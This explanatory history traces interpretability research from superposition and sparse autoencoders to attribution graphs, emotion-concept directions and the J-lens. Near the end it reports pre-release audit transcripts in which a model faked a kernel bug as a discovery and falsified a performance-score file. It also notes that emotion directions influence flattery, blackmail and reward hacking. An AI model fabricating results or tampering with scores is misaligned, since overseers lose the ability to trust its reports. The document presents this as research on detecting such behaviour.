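*Toy Models* showed that training can produce superposition, which nobody had clearly demonstrated before. It was much weaker evidence that superposition explains the neurons in language models, because the researchers had designed the data to consist of separate, rare features that occur independently. They thought some of the geometry was "too elegant to be true" and probably peculiar to the toy network. Later work at Anthropic supported that caution, finding that features extracted from a language model clustered by related meaning instead of spreading out evenly.

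### Changing the network instead

If superposition makes neurons unreadable, one response is to train networks that don't use it. The group had tried this a few months earlier. Many transformers pass the numbers in an MLP layer through a function called GeLU, a smoothed relative of ReLU. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced it with

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

where x is the list of a layer's numbers. The softmax makes the neurons compete. SoLU turns (4, 1, 4, 1) into roughly (2, 0, 2, 0), so large values suppress small ones. It leaves (4, 0, 0, 0) almost unchanged but shrinks (1, 1, 1, 1) to ¼ each, which penalizes a feature spread over many neurons.

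In a blinded test, people could quickly form a clear hypothesis for 60% of the neurons in the SoLU models, compared with 35% in ordinary ones, although the gain was smaller in the largest models. However, SoLU also made the models perform like ones 30–50% smaller. The group recovered the lost performance by adding another layer normalization, a rescaling step, but later suspected that it had let superposition back in. If SoLU shrinks a feature because it is spread across many neurons, the rescaling can enlarge it again. SoLU may have made some features easier to interpret by making others harder to find.

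The group then pushed the idea much further by training models in which only one neuron in a layer could be active at a time. This ruled out superposition, but the neurons still responded to unrelated things, as *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reported a year later. Suppose a text contains one of four equally likely features, A to D, each followed by its own token, and the model has a single neuron that is either on or off.

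- If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time. The average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82.
- If the neuron fires for A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens. The average loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings. Bricken and colleagues concluded that no such design change would produce fully readable language models. The example also shows that a neuron can have several meanings without superposition, so the cat-and-car neuron in InceptionV1 did not prove the superposition hypothesis, which Cammarata rejected in 2026.

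### What a complete list of features was for

The group wanted more than neurons that were easier to interpret. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023), an informal note from May of that year, described what Olah hoped to build once superposition was solved. Safety researchers would like to be able to claim that "a model will never lie". Testing can't establish this, because it covers only the inputs people try, and the dangerous ones may be unlike any of them. With a complete list of a model's features, researchers might be able to go through the list and make claims about everything the model could do.

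Olah called the idea vague and highly speculative and thought there was a significant chance it would not work. It required solving superposition and also the problem of scale, since a large model might have far more features than any team could read. He hoped that features would form families, as curve detectors do, so that people could learn one pattern instead of thousands of separate features. The language models in the SoLU study seemed to have some of these families, such as neurons for a given word in a given language. He would accept help from AI systems if necessary but preferred analysis that people could do themselves, partly because a model used to audit other models might itself be untrustworthy.

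This hope required the group to find all of a model's features. A partial list would be useful for studying the model, but it could not support a claim that the model never does something. In the same month, Anthropic published "Attacking Superposition with Dictionary Learning", a short note by Bricken, Olah and five colleagues.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Dictionary learning is an older statistical method for rewriting data as a sum of a few items from a long list. The model has more features than there are numbers in its activations, so many different sets of features could produce the same activations. Finding the right set becomes possible if most features are absent at any moment, as the toy model assumed. Mathematicians study such problems under the name compressed sensing.

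A sparse autoencoder learns to do this with a network of two layers. For an activation vector x, it computes

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · (x − b_d) + bᵢ)

x̂ = b_d + Σ fᵢ dᵢ

The first line is the encoder. It gives each feature i an activation fᵢ, which is zero or positive. The second line is the decoder, which rebuilds the vector by adding up the features' directions dᵢ, each of length 1, in proportion to their activations. The w's, d's and b's are learned. Training minimizes

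L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

averaged over billions of activation vectors. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, called an L1 penalty, makes every active feature costly, and λ sets how costly.

The earlier example of a car stored across four dog neurons shows why the penalty helps. A photograph of a car and the first kind of dog produced the activations 4, 1, 1 and 1. A dictionary could represent these with one feature per neuron, and the feature activations would add up to 7. It could also use a dog direction (1, 0, 0, 0) and a car direction (½, ½, ½, ½). 3 × dog + 2 × car gives the same four numbers, and the activations add up to only 5. Both descriptions are exact, so the penalty pushes training toward the second, which has separate features for the dog and the car.

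The encoder may not manage this perfectly, because it computes each feature in a single step, and no single step can give the car feature the value 2 for a car, 2 for a car with any of the dogs and 0 for a dog alone. Bricken and colleagues deliberately chose a weak encoder because they worried that a stronger algorithm might extract features that the language model could not read from its own activations. The encoder resembles an MLP layer, so it should separate features about as well as the model does.

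The penalty also makes every active feature a little too small. If a feature's true size is a, the value of f that minimizes (a − f)² + λf is a − λ/2.

This use of the method originated outside Anthropic. Bricken and colleagues credited Lee Sharkey and his collaborators with concentrating on sparse autoencoders while Anthropic still treated them as one option among several. Building on that work, Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues (2023) applied them to a six-layer model and found the resulting features substantially easier to interpret than neurons. Their manuscript came out shortly before Anthropic's, and Cunningham later co-authored Anthropic's next paper, published in May 2024.

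### A model with 512 neurons

For *Towards Monosemanticity*, published in October 2023, Bricken and colleagues trained a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer of 512 neurons. They called it the simplest language model they profoundly did not understand, because their 2021 methods worked on the attention layer but not on the neurons. They then trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors from the MLP layer. Most of their analysis concerns the autoencoder with 4,096 features.

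One of its features responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which this feature is active. That share rises to 98% where the feature is strongly active and falls to 25% where it is barely active. Looking only at this model's neurons would not have revealed the feature, because no neuron responds to Arabic in the same way. The neuron with the most similar activity responds to a mixture of languages other than English, and the feature's direction draws substantially on 27 neurons.

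The group chose such features because a program can easily check whether a token is Arabic. To judge ordinary features, Adam Jermyn, a co-author, scored features and neurons without knowing which was which. He looked at 412 samples from 162 features and neurons. The samples covered weak as well as strong activations, because a neuron with many meanings can look simple if judged only by the texts that activate it most. The group regarded a score above 8 as quite interpretable. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, which meant that Jermyn could not form any hypothesis about the typical neuron.

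The gap is too large to dismiss, but it depends on the judgement of one person, who had a stake in the method. The group therefore also had Claude, Anthropic's language model, explain each feature or neuron and use the explanation to guess which tokens that feature or neuron makes more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where chance is 50%. Features still did better by this measure, but by a much smaller margin.

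The group also intervened in the model, which the Clarity team had long regarded as the proper test of an explanation. Setting the Arabic feature to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. The group also gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and held a feature at a high value while it continued the sequence. The resulting text matched their interpretation of the feature. These tests are stronger evidence because the autoencoder had learned only from the MLP activations, with no information about how they affect the model's output.

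Finally, the researchers trained a second transformer from a different random starting point. Its dictionary contained a very similar Arabic feature, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two. A typical feature had a correlation of 0.72 with its best match in the other model, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

This time the article included an outside replication. Neel Nanda, who had left Anthropic, trained an autoencoder on another one-layer model, released it with a tutorial, and reported that a significant fraction of its features were interpretable. But more than half of the features almost never fired, and nearly all of these rare features detected the same direction. On one input, 95% of them fired at once. Nanda couldn't work out what the direction meant.

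### Claude 3 Sonnet

An autoencoder for a large model can be enormous. Bricken and colleagues calculated that an autoencoder with 100 features for each neuron in a 10,000-neuron layer would have about 20 billion parameters. They thought much of mechanistic interpretability now depended on this kind of engineering problem, which companies like theirs knew how to solve.

Seven months later, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, the medium-sized model that Anthropic had released in March. They studied the residual stream instead of an MLP layer because it is smaller and so takes less compute to work with. They chose the middle of the model, where they expected to find its more abstract features. After using short trial runs to work out how to divide compute between more features and longer training, they trained three dictionaries.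 They counted a feature as dead if it never fired in 10 million tokens.

| Features in the dictionary | Dead features | Features left |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 11.7 million |

On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any token.

Many of the surviving features were more abstract than anything in the one-layer model. They responded to the same idea in several languages and in images, although the autoencoders were trained only on text. The Golden Gate Bridge feature fired most strongly on references to the bridge and weakly on other bridges and tourist attractions. Another feature responded to transport infrastructure, including trains, tunnels and wormholes. To check such labels, Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Opus, a larger Anthropic model, to rate how well about 1,000 activations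 of each feature they tested matched its label, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). The strongest activations all fitted the labels well. The researchers had picked these features because they were easy to interpret, so the ratings are weak evidence about the millions of others.

The researchers also changed the model's behaviour by clamping features, which means holding them at a chosen value. If feature i has activation fᵢ and the researcher wants it to be c, the program replaces the activations x with

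x + (c − fᵢ) dᵢ

and lets the rest of the model run as usual. With the bridge feature held far above its normal range, Claude brought up the Golden Gate Bridge whatever the subject, a demonstration that became known as "Golden Gate Claude". It made a very technical method easy to grasp. It also showed that the feature influences the output, although forcing a feature to an extreme value doesn't reveal how the model uses it in ordinary conversation.

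Other features were relevant to safety, including ones for deception, power-seeking, flattery, bias and security flaws in code. Templeton and colleagues reported that changing these features altered the model's output accordingly, but they warned against reading too much into this, since a model can represent lying without lying itself. The list Olah had described would have to be complete, and they acknowledged that theirs was not. The rarer a concept was in the data, the larger the dictionary seemed to need to be to include a feature for it. Rare concepts, including some of the behaviour that worries safety researchers, were therefore likely to be missing.

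### Features that split

Researchers choose a dictionary's size, and the features change with it. In the one-layer model, the dictionary with 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. The dictionary with 4,096 had three, and larger ones had many more. One dictionary contained over a hundred features for the word "the" in different contexts, such as mathematical writing. If doubling the dictionary produces different features, they are hard to regard as the network's basic units.

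Bricken and colleagues argued that a small dictionary describes coarsely what a large one describes in detail. The three base64 features supported this. One fired mostly on letters and one on digits. The third seemed to follow no rule until the researchers noticed that it responded to base64 strings encoding readable text, a distinction they had not expected the model to make. The finer features also affected the model's predictions differently. A general feature for "the" in mathematics made words like "denominator" more likely, while one for "the" in machine learning did the same for "dataset" and "classifier".

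This reply works well if features split neatly, but the group found that they also merge and recombine as the dictionary grows. The L1 penalty may partly cause this. A single feature for "the in physics" incurs a smaller penalty than separate features for "the" and "physics", even if the model stores the two separately. Bricken and colleagues considered this possibility, but expected that the model does use combined features to some extent, because they allow sharper predictions. They also accepted that some features might be continuous ranges instead of separate items, in which case there may be no correct number of features.

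### What the reconstruction leaves out

An autoencoder never reproduces a model's activations exactly, so some of what the model computes is always lost. Bricken and colleagues measured the effect of this error by replacing an MLP layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction. Compared with deleting the layer, using a reconstruction from 4,096 features avoided 79% of the increase in the model's loss, and using one from 131,072 features avoided 94.5%. For Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues reported that their reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, which does not directly measure the effect on the loss.

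In 2019 Goh had asked for an explanation that could replace the network without any loss, and none of these dictionaries came close. Bricken and colleagues expected what the dictionaries missed to be a long tail of rare features, so each further gain would need more of them. Larger dictionaries reduced the error, but what remained could also include things that no list of directions can capture, and the error figures don't distinguish these from rare features.

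The 79% figure also includes the contribution of every feature in the dictionary, even those nobody can interpret. A stricter test would replace each feature's activation with the value predicted from a written explanation of that feature. Bricken and colleagues did not attempt this because they estimated that it would cost $12,500 to $25,000 at 2023 prices for 100,000 features on a single text of 4,096 tokens.

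### No answer key

The researchers knew the true features in *Toy Models* because they had invented them, but nobody knows the true features of a language model, and researchers have not agreed on what a feature is. Elhage and colleagues preferred to define it as a property that a large enough network would reliably give its own neuron, and admitted that this was slightly circular. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number that would show whether a dictionary was good and didn't find one. One promising candidate, based on the total amount of information in the dictionary and the data, did not match how interpretable the features seemed. They instead inspected features by hand and used measures such as how often each one fires.

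The features might therefore describe patterns in text rather than anything the model does. Bricken and colleagues tested this by randomly shuffling their transformer's weights and training an autoencoder on the shuffled model's activations. It found many features for single words but hardly any others that they could interpret, so the richer features in the original model must have come from what it had learned. The matching features in their second transformer are weaker evidence, since both models had the same design and training data. The interventions show that particular features affect the output, but not whether a different dictionary would have worked just as well. Another test is whether the features are useful in practical tasks, and Google DeepMind later published negative results on this.

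A correct list of features would not explain how a model computes one feature from another. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda pointed out that each feature typically combines a huge number of neurons, each with its own ReLU-like activation function. Tracing one feature's effect on another through an MLP layer can therefore involve most of the layer. To make the connections readable, they used transcoders, which approximate the whole layer with only a few active features at a time.

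## Tracing computation in production models, 2024–2026

In March 2025 Anthropic's interpretability team published two papers on how a model gets from a question to an answer. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues adapted the transcoder method of Dunefsky and colleagues to draw attribution graphs, diagrams of which features influenced which others while a model answered one prompt. In the companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024. In 2026 the team added methods for reading concepts directly from a model's activations, and tried one on transcripts from Anthropic's pre-release tests.

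### Imitating the MLP layers

A transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, so its features can stand in for the layer's neurons. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

aˡ = JumpReLU(W_encˡ xˡ)

ŷˡ = Σ W_decᵏ→ˡ aᵏ, summed over all layers k up to l

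Here xˡ is the residual stream at layer l, aˡ is the list of feature activations there, and ŷˡ is the imitation of the MLP output yˡ. JumpReLU outputs zero for numbers below a learned threshold and leaves larger ones unchanged. Training minimizes

L = Σ ‖ŷˡ − yˡ‖² + λ Σ tanh(c · ‖W_dec,i‖ · aᵢ)

The first sum runs over layers and the second over all features. W_dec,i holds everything that feature i writes, and λ and c are constants that the researchers choose. The tanh function levels off at 1, so a very active feature adds hardly more to the penalty than a moderately active one, whereas the L1 penalty of the 2023 autoencoders kept growing with activation.

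The researchers let features write to many layers because models often strengthen the same feature in successive layers. Given the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary per-layer transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version merged into features in layer 1. In two graphs of a single prompt, the average path from input to output was 3.7 steps long with the per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer one.

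Ameisen and colleagues trained these transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Haiku. The largest one for the research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active on each token. The largest one for Haiku had 30 million, with an average of 235 active. Their normalized errors in reconstructing the MLP outputs were about 11.5% and 21.7%, respectively.

The researchers replaced every MLP layer with the transcoder, left the attention layers unchanged, and called the result the replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same most likely next token as the original half the time. The test was fairly hard because it covered only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Still, the replacement disagreed with the original on half of these tokens, so it cannot be studied as if it were the original.

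### Building a graph for one prompt

The researchers therefore built a corrected copy for each prompt. They ran the original model on the prompt and recorded the attention patterns, the numbers that the normalization steps divide by, and the gap between each real MLP output and its imitation. The copy adds these gaps back in as "error" terms and holds the attention patterns and normalization fixed, so its output matches the original exactly. Because the match is guaranteed by construction, it is not evidence that the copy works in the same way.

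Freezing those parts has a useful effect. The only steps left that are not simple sums are the features' own thresholds, so the influence of one feature s on a later feature t is a single product:

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of s. The weight w(s→t) adds up every route from the directions s writes to the direction t reads, including routes through the frozen attention heads. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature which makes the model say "Austin" receives input from three places. A Texas feature with activation 3 and weight 0.5 contributes 1.5, a "say a capital" feature with activation 2 and weight 0.4 contributes 0.8, and an error term contributes −0.3. The total is 2.0. If the threshold is 1, the feature is active at 2.0, and anyone can see that most of its input came from Texas.

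A graph of this kind has four types of node: active features, the tokens of the prompt, error terms and possible output tokens. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so a program prunes them. It takes the absolute size of each connection and scales the connections entering each node so that they add up to 1. These shares form a table A, and

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

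adds up the influence along paths of one step, two steps, three steps and so on (I is the table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere). If the output takes 40% of its input directly from Texas and 60% from "say Austin", which itself takes half of its input from Texas, then the influence of Texas on the output is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. The program keeps the nodes with the most influence. At the default setting this leaves about a tenth of the nodes and explains about 20% less of the model's behaviour.

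Researchers then label each remaining feature by hand, based on the texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes, and group features that play the same role. In one example, the 18-layer model had to finish an acronym for the invented "National Digital Analytics Group". Three features responded to "Digital" in different cases and contexts, but only the word's first letter mattered here, so the researchers treated them as one. The methods they tried for automating the grouping were not good enough.

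The finished graph is a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers push a group of features in the original to the opposite of its normal value and check whether the other groups and the output change as the graph predicts. The tests are a little lenient, because the researchers hold attention patterns fixed here too, and in the acronym study they reported the range of layers that gave the largest effect on the output. Lindsey and colleagues also noted that some effects on intermediate features agree with the graph automatically because of how they make the change, so they gave most weight to changes in what the model writes.

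### From Dallas to Austin

Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku answers "Austin". A model could do this in two steps, by identifying the state as Texas and then recalling its capital. It could also link Dallas directly to Austin, without using Texas, if the two appeared together often enough in its training data.

In the attribution graph, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", and features for "capital" activate a group that makes the model say the name of a capital. The "Texas" features and this group then activate features that make it say "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues concluded that this two-step route operates alongside a more direct one.

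The researchers then tested this route by suppressing one group of features at a time. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model gave completions that were not capitals.

The most convincing test used a second prompt, in which Oakland replaced Dallas. The researchers identified the California features active on that prompt, then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", which a memorized link between Dallas and Austin could not produce. The answer changed because later parts of the model retrieved the capital of whichever state the middle features represented. The researchers made similar swaps with other places, and the features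 for places that were not US states sometimes had to be activated more strongly.

### Rhymes and sums

The researchers applied the same method to a rhyming couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began. The researchers had expected the model to look for a rhyme only when it reached the last word. Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the rhyme and the words leading up to it. In 25 randomly chosen poems, the researchers injected either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. They found features for upcoming rhymes in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the transcoder missed them or because the model doesn't always choose its rhyme in advance.

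Arithmetic is a simpler case, because a researcher can run all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and see when a feature is active. For 36 + 59, one group of features estimated the rough size of the answer while another computed its last digit. The second group included a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which promoted answers ending in 5. Together, the two groups produced 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. Suppressing the features for the 9 gave 91, though 6 and 6 would suggest 92, and the researchers warned against reading too much into the match between 98 and 9 + 9.

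When asked how it got 95, Haiku described the method taught in schools, including carrying the 1, but the graph contained nothing like that. A model learns to explain addition from explanations people have written, but it learns to add by whatever method lowers its loss, so its explanation need not match its method. Asking a model for its reasons may therefore not reveal how it reached an answer.

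### Where the graphs explain little

Both papers report the method's failures in unusual detail. Lindsey and colleagues estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases all come from that quarter, and even these capture only a small part of what the model does.

Attention is the largest gap. Because the graphs take attention patterns as given, they show what information moved between tokens but not why. Ameisen and colleagues illustrated this with induction heads, which the group had explained in 2021. In a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later says "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows only that "Sally" appeared earlier. It omits the interesting step, which is that the head attended to "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it. They conceded that, on this example, the new method might seem a step backwards.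 The method has the same problem with multiple-choice questions, where the graph shows the model copying the letter B but not how it found the right option.

The mathematics suggests a remedy. If each vector in the residual stream is a sum of features, where feature p has activation f_p and direction d_p, the attention score from the 2021 paper splits into one term for every pair:

score(i, j) = Σ f_p f_q (W_Q d_p) · (W_K d_q), summed over features p at position i and q at position j

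In July 2025, Anthropic's researchers published a method for breaking attention scores into terms, one for each pair of features. A large term for the pair "the current token is *Aunt*" and "the previous token was *Aunt*" would explain why a head attends to "Sally". But with 200 active features at each position, one head has 40,000 terms for each pair of tokens. Several heads may also share the work, so that no one head's terms make sense alone.

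Error terms cause a different kind of failure. They influence other nodes, but researchers cannot tell what they mean or where they came from. In most published examples, the researchers could work around them. But when the model refused a request for malware written in scrambled spelling and random capitals, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, and the researchers could not trace the cause of the refusal. Safety researchers are especially interested in unusual inputs like this one, but the transcoder approximates the model worst on text unlike its training data.

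Features cause two further problems. A graph shows only active features, but a model sometimes behaves as it does because a feature has been suppressed. Haiku has features that lead it to say it can't answer, and features for familiar people suppress them. The researchers found this only by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". Features can also be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. Larger transcoders made the features narrower still.

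### Whether the copy works like the original

A transcoder learns to match the outputs of the MLP layers, but it could compute them differently. To check, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the original model and in the corrected copy, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but they diverged quickly over further layers, especially in size. In a less strict test, the researchers checked whether the influence the graph assigns to a pair of features predicts how much one drops when the other is removed. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graphs are a good guide to which connections matter, though they predict exact effects several layers away poorly.

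In 2026 a more specific objection appeared, which concerns the very property that makes cross-layer transcoders convenient. Suppose a small network has three inputs, each on or off. Its first layer computes u, which is on when A and B are both on. Its second layer computes v, which is on when u and C are both on. An honest description has two steps, and when all three inputs are on, it uses two active features. But a cross-layer transcoder could instead learn these two features, both in the first layer:

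- "A, B and C", which writes u to the first layer and v to the second
- "A and B without C", which writes only u

Only one of these features is ever active at a time. The transcoder reproduces the network's outputs perfectly with a lower sparsity penalty, but its graph shows one step where the network takes two. Experiments on a toy network with a known circuit found that transcoders rewrite deep circuits as sums of shallow ones, and that common sparsity penalties encourage this. Preliminary evidence suggests the same happens in real language models, where per-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes give sharply different circuits for the same behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues had already suspected something similar in the Copenhagen example, where a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other disappears from the cross-layer graph.

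If the bias is towards fewer steps, a step missing from a graph is weak evidence that the model skips it. A step that does appear, like Texas, is harder to dismiss, and the swap experiment on the original model independently supports that step.

The obvious way to test such doubts is on known circuits, since Claude's true circuits are unknown. Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, did this in June 2025 in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*. Circuit tracing spread quickly beyond Anthropic, unlike the company's 2021 software, so others could join in. In August 2025, *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) announced a joint post on the method by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode. By then, visitors to Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, could make graphs for the open model Qwen3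 4B and change its features.

### Emotion concepts

In the two main papers of 2026, researchers stopped trying to trace every step of a model's computation. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, published in April, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, including Olah, asked why Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes writes as if it had feelings, and whether this affects what it does.

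The researchers began with 171 words for emotions, such as "calm" and "desperate". For each word, Sonnet wrote 1,200 short stories in which a character feels that emotion. The researchers averaged the model's activations over those stories and subtracted the average over all emotions to get a direction for each word. They also removed from these the directions along which activations vary a lot in emotionally neutral text. This method needs no dictionary or training, but it finds only concepts that researchers choose in advance.

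A direction obtained this way might merely detect emotional vocabulary. To rule that out, the researchers wrote prompts in which only a number changed, such as the dose of a painkiller someone says they have taken. Activations along the emotion directions changed as the dose rose from safe to dangerous.

In the main experiment, the researchers tested the model's preferences among 64 activities by asking it to choose between every pair. They converted the choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Ratings correlated positively with the activation of the "blissful" direction on the activity's name (r = 0.71) and negatively with that of the "hostile" direction (r = −0.74).

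The researchers then added an emotion direction to the activations while the model read the names of half the activities. Adding "blissful" raised the ratings of those activities by an average of 212 points, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. By the Elo formula used in chess, if the model had chosen an activity half the time, it would now choose it about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across 35 emotions, the directions that had correlated best with preference also shifted it most (r = 0.85).

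This is good evidence that the directions affect the model's choices, but weaker evidence for 35 separate emotions, since a single scale from pleasant to unpleasant could produce much of the pattern. Sofroniew and colleagues also report that the directions influence flattery, blackmail and reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring). They call the phenomenon "functional emotions" and say it does not imply subjective experience. They found no persistent emotional state in the model's activity, only representations that track whichever emotion is relevant at a given point in the text.

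Stanford's Luo Lab, commenting from neuroscience, thought the experiments were useful as a kind of psychiatric monitoring for language models, but found it debatable whether they could teach anyone about emotion in brains. Sofroniew and colleagues had shown mainly that the directions exist and have effects. *Do LLMs “Feel”?*, a separate paper at a 2026 machine learning conference, was closer to the old circuits work. It used texts free of emotion words to look for the specific parts of a model that produce emotion signals.

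### Words a model is ready to say

The second paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), appeared on 6 July 2026, the same day as Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026). The paper takes its framework from global workspace theory in neuroscience. According to this theory, most of the brain's work happens in specialized processes that people are unaware of. Information becomes consciously accessible, meaning that a person can report it and reason with it, when it enters a shared store of limited size that many of those processes can read.

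To look for something comparable, the researchers devised the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table of gradients. Here it records how fast each number in the model's final vector would change if each number in a middle layer's vector rose. The researchers computed it at many positions in 1,000 texts and averaged the results:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), over texts, positions t and positions t′ at or after t

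Here h(t) is the residual stream in the middle layer at position t. For any new text, the method multiplies the middle layer's vector by J and then by W_U, the model's matrix for turning vectors into token scores. This gives a ranked list of words that the vector tends to make the model say, now or later. Averaging over many texts separates a general readiness to say a word from the vector's effect in one sentence. The logit lens, an older method, applies W_U directly without J and works well only in the later layers.

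The researchers can also use the lens to edit a vector. Each word has its own direction, and they can swap the amounts of two words in the vector while leaving the rest unchanged. In a toy example where "spider" is (1, 0, 0) and "ant" is (0, 1, 0), the swap turns (3, 0.5, 2) into (0.5, 3, 2).

The researchers tried the same method on the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", which has the same structure as the Dallas one. The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it ranked high in the lens at intermediate layers of Sonnet 4.5. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" inside the model, its answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, similar swaps produced the wrong answer that fit the new word 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

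### A small part of the activity

The lens directions never account for more than 10% of the residual stream's variance above chance, and about 25 of them are meaningfully active at once. To find out whether this small part has a special role, the researchers measured each hidden concept by another method, averaging activations over prompts that imply it. They split the result into the part that a few lens directions could express, which they called the J-space component, and the rest. Then they repeated the exchange with each part on 90 two-step questions.

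| What the researchers exchanged | Answers that followed the exchange |
|---|---|
| The lens directions for the two words | 60% |
| Only the J-space component | 61% |
| Only the rest, which holds most of the variance | 28% |
| Only the rest, with the J-space component held at its original value | 6% |

Some tasks don't seem to need the lens directions. After the model had read a passage in Spanish, swapping the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" changed the language it named, and changed the famous author it suggested from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish. Removing the ten strongest lens directions at every position reduced accuracy on two-step questions to near zero at the heaviest setting, but hardly affected sentiment classification or multiple-choice tests. Accuracy on arithmetic problems fell much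 less if the model could write out its working.

Some of these results follow from how the lens is built. It selects directions by their effect on the model's output, so a connection with verbal reports is expected, as the researchers acknowledge. The results on silent reasoning and on language are more informative, because the lens's definition doesn't guarantee them. The broadest claim, that many different processes read from the same store, has mixed support. In a test of 16 questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, swapping one item for another gave the correct new answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 with a stronger intervention. Swaps between numbers succeeded least often. The lens also covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and it shows little meaningful content in the first third of the model, perhaps because it fails there.

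Anthropic invited outside experts to respond to the paper and collected their replies in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Two of them, Dehaene and Naccache, were among the three scientists who developed the version of global workspace theory that inspired the work. They wrote *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) after several exchanges with Lindsey in May and June. The paper was still changing then, partly in response to their questions. They put the passages about later findings in italics, so readers can see some of what the exchange produced. This process was more open than the one for the 2021 paper on transformers, whose advisers' objections stayed private, although Anthropic still chose the commentators.

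Gurnee and colleagues describe limits to the comparison with the brain. In the theory, information circulates through loops between brain regions, whereas a transformer passes it once through a stack of layers. They found no clearly separate specialized processes, and they took no position on subjective experience. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which reproduces a small example on an open model, likewise concludes that the work does not show whether Claude has experiences.

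Both 2026 papers study representations far more than weights. The emotion directions are averages of activations, and the J-lens condenses everything after a given layer into one table without explaining what those layers do. Gurnee and colleagues did examine some weights, and found that MLP layers amplify lens directions up to about ten times as much as random ones and that a small set of attention heads copies lens directions between positions. But neither paper reconstructs how a model works out "spider" from "the animal that spins webs", which is the kind of explanation the attribution graphs attempted.

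### Inspecting models before release

Before releasing a model, Anthropic runs an alignment audit, in which testers look for deception and other harmful behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to transcripts from the audit of Opus 4.6. In one, the model had failed to find a bug in an operating system's kernel and decided to insert a fake one and present it as a discovery. The lens gave "panic" when the model changed course and "fake" as it wrote the word "add", before its text mentioned any deception. In another, the model falsified the file that recorded a performance score, and the lens gave "manipulation". A case from the Opus 4.5 system card, Anthropic's published report on the model's tests, was more reassuring. A tester supplied invented news about Anthropic, the model ignored it without comment, and the lens gave "fake", "injection" and "fraud".

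These cases come from transcripts that people already knew were strange. An auditor would also need to know how often "fake" appears when a model is working honestly. The words are easy to misread too, since a direction that makes a model likely to say "panic" is not the same thing as a state of panic.

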